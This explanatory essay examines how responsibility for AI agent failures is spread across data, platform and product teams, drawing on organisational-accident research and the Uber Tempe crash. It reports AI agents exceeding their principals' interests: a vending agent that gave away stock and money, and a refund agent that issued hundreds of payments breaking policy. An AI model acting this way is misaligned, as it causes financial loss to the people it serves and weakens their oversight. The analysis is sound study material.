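# How Accountability for AI Risks Is Lost or Assigned Between Data, Platform and Product Teams

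## The teams behind an AI agent and the problem of many hands

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as databases, code or email. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Different teams in a company add what the task needs, such as documents to consult, permission to use other systems, written instructions and a screen for the customer. Accountability for the agent's risks concerns which of these people must notice that something could go wrong, who may decide what to do about it, and who has to explain afterwards. Political philosophers and accident researchers have asked such questions about large organisations for decades. Agents are a new case because they act inside a firm's systems with little supervision, and their behaviour depends on the combination of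 everything the teams have put into them.

The legal study *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine and told it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. With better models and a second agent as "CEO", it later did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation 5. These losses were trivial, but a retailer that lets an agent pay money to its customers could lose more, and more people would have had a part in the loss.

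### The stages and the people who run them

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) traces who works on each step of building a machine-learning system. One group formulates the problem by choosing data and turning a vague aim into a task that a model can learn. Others may then pick the type of model and the training procedure. Developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a metric such as average accuracy. Another group monitors the model after release. Few firms do all of this themselves. Most use a model that a large company has already trained, so they inherit the choices of people they have never met, and the number of contributors has no clear upper limit.

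A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' refund requests. Its teams might divide the work as follows, though job titles vary and one person in a small firm may do several of these jobs.

| Stage | Who usually runs it | Their part in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data team, who collect, label, clean and maintain what a model learns from or retrieves | Put the refund policies into a searchable index |
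| Model | An outside developer, who trains it, and a few specialists at the retailer, who select it | Choose the model and its version |
| Platform | The platform team, who serve models to the rest of the firm and control routing, tools, permissions and logs | Grant the agent permission to make payments |
| Product | The product team, who write the prompts, design the features and decide what users can do | Write the agent's prompt, its standing instructions |
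| Operations | Support managers and engineers on call | Watch refund totals and respond to incidents |
| Alongside all stages | Safety, security and legal staff | Test for misuse, protect accounts, check contracts and legal duties |

Between the stages lie handoffs, the points at which one team's output becomes another team's input.

In March the retailer shortens its return period for electronics from 60 days to 30. The data team adds the new policy page to the index and keeps the old one, which the agent still needs for purchases made before the change. By June the old page no longer applies to any purchase, but nobody removes it. Meanwhile, in May, the platform team raises the limit on payments without human approval from $50 to $500 at the request of returns warehouse staff, whose software shares a permission role with the agent. In July the product team shortens the prompt, replacing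 an instruction to pass a case to an employee whenever two policy pages conflict with one to settle each request within one conversation.

A customer asks for a refund on $400 headphones 45 days after buying them. The agent retrieves both pages, follows the one that allows 60 days, and issues the refund. It does the same several hundred times before the finance department notices.

Every team had tested its own part. The data team checked that a search for the return period brings up the current page. The platform team checked that no payment exceeds the limit and that the log records each one. The product team ran the new prompt through two hundred sample conversations, using a copy of the policies that held only current pages. All of these tests would still pass today, but the wrong refunds required all three teams' changes. If the index had held only the current page, the agent would have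 refused the customer. With the $50 limit, an employee who knows the policy would have seen the case first. With the old prompt, the agent would have sent the case to an employee because the pages disagreed.

This is a cross-stage risk, which arises from the combination of several teams' work and is not visible in any one part. In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, a short note on data ethics, Reinhart (2022) distinguishes two difficulties that occur together in such a case. Many people worked on the system, and many factors combined in a way that nobody anticipated.

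### Accountability, blame and ownership

A review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone counted 113 conceptions of accountability, according to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026). Writers on algorithms have often drawn on the political scientist Mark Bovens. His 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, even if the forum never imposes any. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they include a veto over the actor's decisions.

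Inside the retailer, the forum might be a release board or an internal auditor. A product manager is accountable to the board if she must explain the July prompt to it, answer its questions and accept that it may block her next change. If she only posts the prompt where all employees can read it, she is being transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability because nobody in particular has to examine it. A software rule against payments above $500 controls conduct beforehand without anyone explaining anything, so it is not accountability either. Accountability comes after the fact, although people who expect questions adjust what they do in advance. They may also adjust too far. Cranefield and Oren cite a warning from the political scientists March and Olsen that the prospect of being called to account makes people wary of change and risk.

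In everyday speech, "responsible" covers all this and more. *Risk and Responsibility* (van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2013) lists nine senses of the word, and in the refund case several of them fit different people. The engineer who entered the new limit is a cause of the wrong refunds, but he deserves blame only if he was also at fault. Liability concerns who must pay for damage, and a company can owe damages even if none of its employees is to blame. Accountability need not follow causation, blame or liability. As Cooper and colleagues observe, a forum may call on someone who did not directly cause the harm because that person holds a certain office or can explain what happened.

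Ownership covers future duties as well as responsibility for past events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes asking who was at fault from asking what falls within a person's sphere of duties, as a child's care falls within a parent's. The owner of a risk is the person or team the firm expects to notice it, decide what to do about it and answer for the result. Ownership therefore combines obligation, authority and accountability, but a firm can assign one without the others. For example, it can name someone as the owner of a risk without giving them the power to stop a release. The invented retailer has a different problem, which is that no one owns the wrong refunds caused by the combination of its index, permissions and prompt, even though each of those has an owner.

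### Many hands and other barriers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem, argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everybody together. He thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it was better to keep asking whether each person had caused the outcome and had acted voluntarily. Bovens describes how such an organisation looks from outside. Decisions cross many desks, and committee members inherit rules from their predecessors and leave before their own rules take effect, so what the organisation does comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The retailer's old policy page could easily have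 been left up in this way, if the employee who meant to delete it in June had changed jobs in May.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability, and returned to the barriers in a later paper with Cooper and colleagues. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people deserve blame for harm they cause through faulty action. Each barrier makes some part of this harder to establish, such as who caused the harm or whether their action was faulty.

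The problem of many hands obscures what caused a failure. Nobody in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate modules and borrow code from outsiders, the finished system depends on other systems, and the hardware may also fail. Calling errors "bugs" obscures fault, because if errors are a natural hazard of software, nobody has to answer for them. Machine learning has made that excuse more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can attribute any single mistake to the remaining 6 per cent, and if accuracy later falls, they may call that a bug too, even if the cause was negligence. The computer can also serve as a scapegoat, because people look less hard for a responsible person once they can say "the agent did it". Nissenbaum called the last barrier to accountability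 ownership without liability, where "ownership" means owning the software, not owning a risk. Companies sell or license programs but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of service.

Blaming a bug would be hard to justify at the retailer, since the model followed a page that the data team had supplied and an instruction that the product team had written. The remaining barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, which with agents also extends beyond the firm. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what the model provider, the provider of the finished system and the company that deploys it each know, and that legal duties of disclosure do too little to close those gaps.

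### Does anyone at the retailer meet the conditions?

So far the problem could be one of evidence, where an outsider cannot tell who did what but a patient investigator might. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, uses a stricter definition. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book defines the problem as a case in which the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome, but none of the individuals can. In such a case, even complete information would not identify an individual to hold responsible.

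Deciding whether the wrong refunds qualify requires conditions for individual responsibility. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist list five that recur in the philosophical literature, but note that philosophers dispute their exact content and whether all five are necessary. The person must have the capacity to act responsibly, have helped cause the outcome, have done something wrong, have acted freely, and have known what would follow or been reasonably able to know it. The retailer's employees are competent adults, so they meet the capacity condition.

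Causal contribution is also easy to show. All three teams are causes, because no wrong refund would have gone out if the old page, the higher limit or the new prompt had been missing. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, warns that this only makes each team one causal factor among many. Singling out the most important one takes a further judgement about what we expect of people in that position. Thompson also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had another sufficient act not occurred. Suppose two teams had each left a copy of the old page in the index. Each could say that the refunds would have gone out anyway, and if that excuse worked for both, nobody would be responsible. Under Thompson's rule, both teams are causes.

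Nor was anybody forced to act as they did. The platform engineer may have had a deadline from the warehouse, and the product manager may have had a target for conversations closed without staff. Thompson interprets "I had no choice" as a complaint about the range of options, and here there were others, such as a separate permission role for the warehouse. But nobody could change another team's part. For example, the people who wrote the prompt could not change the payment limit.

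Wrongdoing is harder to find. Keeping the old page was the right decision in March, though it had become careless by June. Raising a limit for colleagues who need it looks like ordinary service. The product team could be called negligent for testing only against a clean copy, in the sense that it was unaware of a risk it could and should have known about. Even so, these faults are small compared with the loss. Thompson sees the same disproportion in oil spills and financial crises, where the damage exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong.

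Responsibility here depends mostly on knowledge. The data team did not know that the agent could pay out $500 by itself, the platform team had no reason to read policy pages, and the product team assumed that the live index looked like its test copy. *The Problem of Many Hands*, a TU Delft teaching case, describes a promising new material for firefighters' clothing that turns out to cause cancer on contact with washing powder, and an employee dies. It concludes that none of the four people involved could be held responsible. Nobody in that case seems to have known of the danger. At the retailer, every relevant fact was on record in the index, the permission settings and the prompt's history, and an hour spent comparing them would have exposed the danger. Whether anyone "could reasonably have known" therefore depends on whether comparing them was anyone's job, which the firm decides when it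 divides up the work.

Thompson argues that we can reject an executive's plea of ignorance if mistakes of that kind were probable, even if we cannot show that she should have foreseen the particular one. This makes the head of engineering a candidate for responsibility, because someone who lets three teams change one agent separately can expect their changes to clash sooner or later. If that is right, the refund case is not a pure instance of the problem of many hands on the strict definition, because one individual meets the conditions for responsibility, at least for failing to arrange a joint check.

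Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have in general been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. They later distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where several people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmentation describes the retailer better. The data team can answer for the page and the platform team for the limit, and a manager who asks either team about the refunds will get an accurate answer that doesn't help.

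### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias reached a similar conclusion without referring to the number of people involved. He used the phrase "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Matthias argued that makers and operators cannot, in principle, predict what such machines will do once they have learned from experience, so they lack the control that responsibility requires, and the machines themselves cannot bear blame. The same gap would exist if one person built, trained and ran a learning machine alone. The problem of many hands can also occur without learning machines, for example among the clerks of a large ministry.

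The vending machine illustrates the difference. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody at Anthropic had given it a policy page that would have let anyone predict this. The refund agent, by contrast, did more or less what a new employee would have done with the same pages, instructions and limit. Real failures will often mix the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the search for the causes of a computer-related disaster usually leads in many directions. But Matthias's argument probably weakens as people gain experience with agents. Nobody can predict an agent's next odd act, but people who have watched agents give away stock can expect more acts of that kind, and Thompson's standard for executives requires only that much foresight.

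### Holding the firm responsible

One may reply that the retailer is responsible whether or not any of its staff are. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this view philosophically, arguing that an organised group can properly be held responsible and can form its own judgements, which may differ from those of its members. For example, suppose three managers vote on whether the refund agent may go on paying without human approval. They agree that it may if and only if the policies are current, the limit is safe and the prompt is sound.

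| | Policies current? | Limit safe? | Prompt sound? | Let the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the separate questions and draws the conclusion from those votes, it approves, even though every manager would refuse if asked directly. The approval is then the committee's and, in a sense, not that of any member. Pettit concluded in 2007 that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, which Braham and van Hees report he called a "problem of no hands". *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* finds nothing in a random collection of people that could carry responsibility beyond that of its members. A firm, unlike a random collection of people, has procedures for making decisions. The managers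 may still bear some responsibility, since each of them saw the committee reach a result that he or she thought wrong and could have objected.

The argument also has practical appeal. Most Western legal systems accept that organisations can be liable, and Bovens points out that a court or regulator pursuing the organisation need not work out which official did what.

A firm can pay a fine, but an employee has to delete the old page from the index. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, makes a similar argument that whatever organisations are, individual members suffer many of the consequences and individual officials have to respond. He accepts holding organisations responsible but objects to holding only them responsible. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, and the engineer who asked twice for the page's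 removal is treated the same as the colleague who ignored her.

Holding the head of the organization accountable does not settle who was responsible either. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the head answers to the outside world and then questions the managers below, who question their own staff. Each line of questioning stays within one team, but the refund fault spans three, and the only person in charge of all three may be a senior executive who knows little about indexes or permission roles. Thompson adds that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", few consequences tend to follow, at least in politics, and the search for others who were responsible often stops. He finds a similar loss of accountability in the 9/11 Commission's report, which declined to assign individual blame. Its statement that "information was not shared" does not identify whose role to redesign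 to prevent a repetition.

Thompson proposes making specific people responsible for the organisation's design. After a failure, an inquiry separates individual errors from structural defects, and the organisation then appoints overseers who must watch how the parts fit together and change them or recommend changes. If a structural defect later causes harm, it is clear whom to blame, even though many people contributed. Thompson concedes the irony that this solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands, though with more exact duties. The overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, and in the 2017 essay Thompson admits that these conflict, because much of the best knowledge comes from friends in the organisation. An engineer from the retailer's own platform team would spot the shared permission role at once, but she would also be judging colleagues she is friendly with.

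## How organisational accidents develop from ordinary decisions

The retailer lost money through three changes made over several months by people who were doing their jobs. Researchers who study industrial disasters call such an event an organisational accident because it results from decisions at several levels of an organisation rather than one person's error. Most of their cases come from mining, shipping, aviation and nuclear power, and caused far more harm than the retailer's wrong refunds. The researchers offer different explanations of how ordinary decisions add up to a disaster, and they disagree about whether good management can always prevent one.

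### Problems that build up unnoticed

In October 1966 a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. A local engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years earlier. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into Aberfan and two other disasters, and concluded that all three disasters had been developing for years.

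During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate, and people overlook or misread them until a further event brings them together. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists the reasons he gave: staff hold rigid beliefs, focus on a "decoy" problem instead of a larger one, disregard complaints from outsiders, let precautions go out of date or are reluctant to fear the worst. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) adds that problems intensify because nobody acts on the warnings an organisation has filtered out.

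Turner attributed this to the limits on what an organisation can examine, rather than to carelessness. Because its members cannot examine everything, they coordinate partly by agreeing that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". The retailer's data team ignores payment limits and its platform team ignores policy pages, and the firm could hardly work otherwise. The danger arises when every team ignores the same question, such as whether the live index still holds old pages.

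The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that accident investigators look only at systems that failed, not at similar systems that did not. Many firms may have outdated pages and unanswered complaints without ever suffering a serious loss, and we cannot learn how many from inquiries into disasters.

### Latent conditions and layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two kinds of human failure. Active failures, usually committed by pilots, train drivers and control room staff, have an immediate bad effect. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are earlier decisions that do no harm until other events combine with them. Designers and managers are the most likely to make these. Reason compared them to pathogens that stay in the body without causing disease until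 stress or another agent triggers it. In the refund case, the old page, the higher limit and the new prompt were all latent conditions, and an ordinary customer request was enough to trigger them.

Reason supported the distinction with data from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Its analysts examined 180 events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. People had created at least 92 per cent of these causes, but the plants' operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. The figures depend on how the analysts sorted the causes, and probably few of the events came close to disaster. Still, a firm that retrained only its operators would have left most of the causes in place.

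Hazardous industries protect themselves with several layers of defence, such as alarms, procedures and automatic shutdown. Reason's best-known picture shows these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), the model took about ten years to develop, and Reason's colleague John Wreathall directly influenced it.

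Reason also explained why the holes in an organisation's defences tend to grow. Spending on production has fairly certain results that managers learn of quickly, whereas spending on safety mostly results in an absence of accidents, which could also be due to luck.

He acknowledged that the pathogen idea was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. The retailer faces this problem. Its index may hold hundreds of outdated pages, nearly all of them harmless, and in June nothing distinguished the one about electronics from the rest. Someone could have found it by asking which pages affect payments, but only if they knew that the agent could now pay out $500.

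### Three checks that share a blind spot

Layers of defence multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a firm runs three checks on every release, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If the checks are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that the three checks share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 5 per cent of faults. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, so its miss rate *q* on the other 95 per cent is given by 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, or *q* ≈ 0.053. If the checks are independent on those remaining faults, the share of all faults that all three miss is 0.05 + 0.95*q*³ ≈ 0.0501. This is about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times the earlier share.

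| Out of 10,000 faults | Independent checks | Checks with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Each check misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All three miss | 10 | 501 |
| All four miss, after adding another check of the same kind | 1 | 500 |

Each team sees the same 10 per cent miss rate in both columns, so no team can discover the problem from its own results. A fourth check with the same blind spot would catch almost nothing new. Even a check that misses half of all faults would cut the 501 to about 250, provided it misses them for unrelated reasons.

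A shared test set can create such a blind spot. If the retailer's data and platform teams had also tested with the product team's clean copy of the policies, all three teams would have given their approval without testing what the agent does when it encounters an old page. A shared assumption can have the same effect, for example if all three teams believe an employee will review any unusual refund. So can a shared model, if the retailer uses a second copy of the agent's model to check the agent's decisions.

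### Drift under pressure

Pressure to save money is another shared cause, and it can weaken every defence in a company at once. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) drew on court reports on several disasters, including Chernobyl and Bhopal. He argued that the organisations had moved steadily towards an accident because they were trying to cut costs in a competitive market, and that the disasters were not a coincidence of independent failures.

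One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen looked beyond the crew member who should have closed the doors and drew a tree of decisions by people in different places at different times. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, passenger managers let too many people aboard and truck companies carried excess loads. Operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth did not suit it, and pressed the crew to save time. Reason notes that the docking facilities and an unusually high tide had left the ship trimmed nose-down. People in each department were trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how much the others had reduced the ship's margin of safety.

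Rasmussen pictured work as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers try to keep the firm away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary, and people often cannot see where it is.

Layers of defence make danger harder to see. If one defence fails while the others hold, no accident happens, so nobody repairs the failed defence. How safe one person's decision is then depends on what other people have done to their own defences. The retailer's $500 limit was fairly safe while the old prompt referred cases with conflicting policies to an employee. When the product team removed that prompt, neither it nor the platform team knew that the platform team was relying on it.

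If Rasmussen is right, removing the "root cause" of an accident may only postpone it, because ordinary variation in somebody's work will eventually trigger it another way. He thought safety campaigns help only as long as managers keep up the pressure, and that wider margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. That is good advice if a firm can find the boundary. The retailer could count refunds that break the current policy, but a firm whose agent might leak confidential files may have nothing similar to count.

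### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people inside a drifting organisation may not notice that anything is changing. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* is about the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that enough safety margin remained and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle's safe return then counted as evidence that they had been right.

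Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and doing so helped turn a warning into an accepted condition. When engineers at the booster's manufacturer objected on the eve of the launch that the weather was too cold, they had to argue against years of formal decisions that the joint was safe enough. Vaughan also blamed the way information travelled, which she traced to NASA's competitive environment, internal structure and regulators in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes.

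In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Official inquiries lasted almost two years but found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, describes a "practical drift" between groups that seldom work together, in which local practice slowly separates from the written procedure. The rules required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered. Army helicopters had come to fly in earlier routinely, but the fighter pilots still expected no friendly aircraft there.

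Each group's habits worked well on ordinary days. The danger came from each group assuming that the others still followed the original plan. The retailer's product team similarly assumed that the live index was as clean as its test copy.

### Safety as a problem of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents happen when an organisation fails to enforce a rule that must hold for a system to be safe. Regulators, managers, engineers and software all act as controllers. Each gives instructions to the level below, receives information back, and decides what to do next using a model of the system's current state. If that model is wrong, a controller can cause harm even though every component works as designed.

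For the refund agent, one constraint would be that no payment may break the current policy without an employee's approval. An analyst would ask who enforces this constraint and how that person would learn of a violation. At the retailer, the limit, the prompt and the index had together enforced it by accident, and the finance department got its first useful information after several hundred refunds. An analyst could have asked both questions in May, before any money was lost, which partly answers Reason's worry that latent failures are recognised only afterwards.

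Engineers have begun to apply Leveson's method to AI developers. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published scenario in which an AI company deploys an agent internally, and concluded that the method can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. Because the scenario is hypothetical, the exercise tests how many dangers the method can identify, but not whether using it would reduce accidents.

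### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in 1979 and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident, however good its safety devices. A system is complex if small failures can interact in ways that nobody expected and that operators cannot understand at the time. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly that nobody can intervene. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

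Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes them as "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure". They also treat people's ability to vary what they do as a way to prevent errors, while other firms might try to suppress it.

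A long safe record cannot refute Perrow, because he does not say when an accident must happen and because the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that were already doing well. His concepts of complexity and coupling are also difficult to use in analysis and probably overlap, according to the second edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed.

Near misses are more informative, though both sides can cite them as evidence. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental detonation. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a faulty connection turned the alarm into the signal to launch, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear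 weapons before an officer stopped them. A believer in high reliability can point out that the officer stopped the planes. Sagan gave more weight to the fact that a safety device had created the danger, and judged that the records supported Perrow's view.

Comparisons between similar organisations would be better evidence. Reason cites a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies matched on other characteristics. The two groups differed most in top managers' concern with safety, and next most in whether they had an effective system for collecting safety information. This suggests that management matters considerably, at least for accidents common enough to be counted. Perrow later accepted much of this. In a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, he attributes the vast majority of disasters to organisational and social causes and only a few to complexity and coupling.

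The dispute therefore concerns a small class of accidents, and a firm can act on both views. The retailer could both train its staff to look for trouble and hold every refund above $50 for a day. The delay would loosen the coupling even if nobody foresaw how the index, the limit and the prompt would interact.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is an early official investigation of an AI developer as an organisation. It was written by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign fault. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from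 any crosswalk.

The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's trainers had taught the test drivers to watch for such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

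The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The engineers had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. It did not alert the driver during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

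The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

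That left the driver, who had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Until the autumn of 2017 Uber had put a second employee in each car, mainly to take notes on the system's behaviour. It removed this person once a tablet made note-taking easier, and could then run more cars. Supervisors had video of every driver but rarely watched it. In the eleven months to February 2018 their checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained half of them and dismissed the others.

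The engineers who delayed the braking, the managers who removed the second employee and the supervisors who left the videos unwatched all relied on the driver to pay attention. Research cited by the NTSB had long found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. One predictable lapse of attention could therefore defeat several defences, much as the shared blind spot did in the calculation.

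Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had the job of noticing this. The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division and no safety plan that divided responsibility for assessing risks. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there.

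The courts dealt only with the driver. A county prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors first charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

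This crash gives little support to Perrow's theory. People cross roads between crosswalks every day, and Uber's own trainers had foreseen that they would. Rasmussen's idea of drift fits better, because Uber removed one defence to avoid a technical conflict and another to put more cars on the road, and neither change did any visible harm for months.

### Where the comparison with airlines and reactors is weak

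Rasmussen was already worried in 1997 that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than the law. But a reactor stays much the same for years, so its staff have time to learn how it behaves. A company can change an AI agent's prompt several times a week, and an outside developer may replace the model the agent runs on. An aircraft carrier's crew develops its careful habits through long practice with the same equipment, and a product team may not be able to develop them for a system it has recently rebuilt.

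Airlines and nuclear operators also learn from one another's failures. The NTSB could investigate Uber because the software was driving a car on a public road, but a wrong refund or a leak of customers' data is outside a transport investigator's remit. Even for self-driving cars, disclosure was patchy. The NTSB noted that 16 companies had sent the federal regulator a voluntary safety assessment by the time of its report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Without outside investigators, a firm may learn only from its own accidents, and only if it chooses to examine them.

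Team boundaries are also less stable than they were for Snook's pilots and helicopter crews, who belonged to lasting units. If the retailer reorganises twice a year, a diagram of who controls the agent may be out of date before anyone uses it, and the person who knew why the warehouse shared a permission role may be working on something else.

In other respects a software firm has an easier task, because it can safely test a dangerous combination of conditions, whereas a ferry company cannot send a full ship to sea with its bow doors open as a test. The retailer can run its agent every night on a copy of the live system, with the old page, the higher limit and the new prompt all in place, and check the next morning how much money the agent would have given away.

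## Why people who notice a shared risk may not act

A nightly test of the refund agent protects the retailer only if someone acts on the result. Suppose the retailer posts each result in a channel that the data, platform and product teams all read, and one morning's result shows that the agent would have given away $3,000. Every reader can see that something is wrong and knows that the others have seen it too. Each may then do less than if they were the only one who had seen it, because somebody else could act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

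### The seizure experiment

Newspapers reported in 1964 that 38 people had witnessed a murder in New York without helping the victim. The reports prompted the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to stage an emergency in their laboratory. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes the experiment. A student came for what she thought was a discussion of college life. She sat alone in a small room and took part over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. All the other voices were recordings. One was a man's. He had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The student could not talk to the others she believed were listening or find out what they were doing.

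The experimenters varied how many other people each participant believed were listening, and timed how long she took to leave the room and report a seizure.

| Other listeners she believed in | Students | Reported it before his voice cut off | Seconds taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 |

All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 per cent of those in the largest groups ever did. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn between guilt and the fear of making fools of themselves. Other listeners made it easier to stay undecided, because they shared the duty and any blame, and one of them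 might already have gone for help.

When the experimenters asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that this had not affected them. A manager who asks her staff whether they are relying on one another to raise warnings may get the same sincere but mistaken answer.

The victim's chances of getting help were better than the last row suggests. If each of five listeners independently has a 31 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener. But help would have come later with five listeners. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone listener would have helped within 45 seconds of the seizure starting in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. A similar delay at the retailer would mean more wrong refunds, even if somebody eventually looked into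 them.

### When people do help

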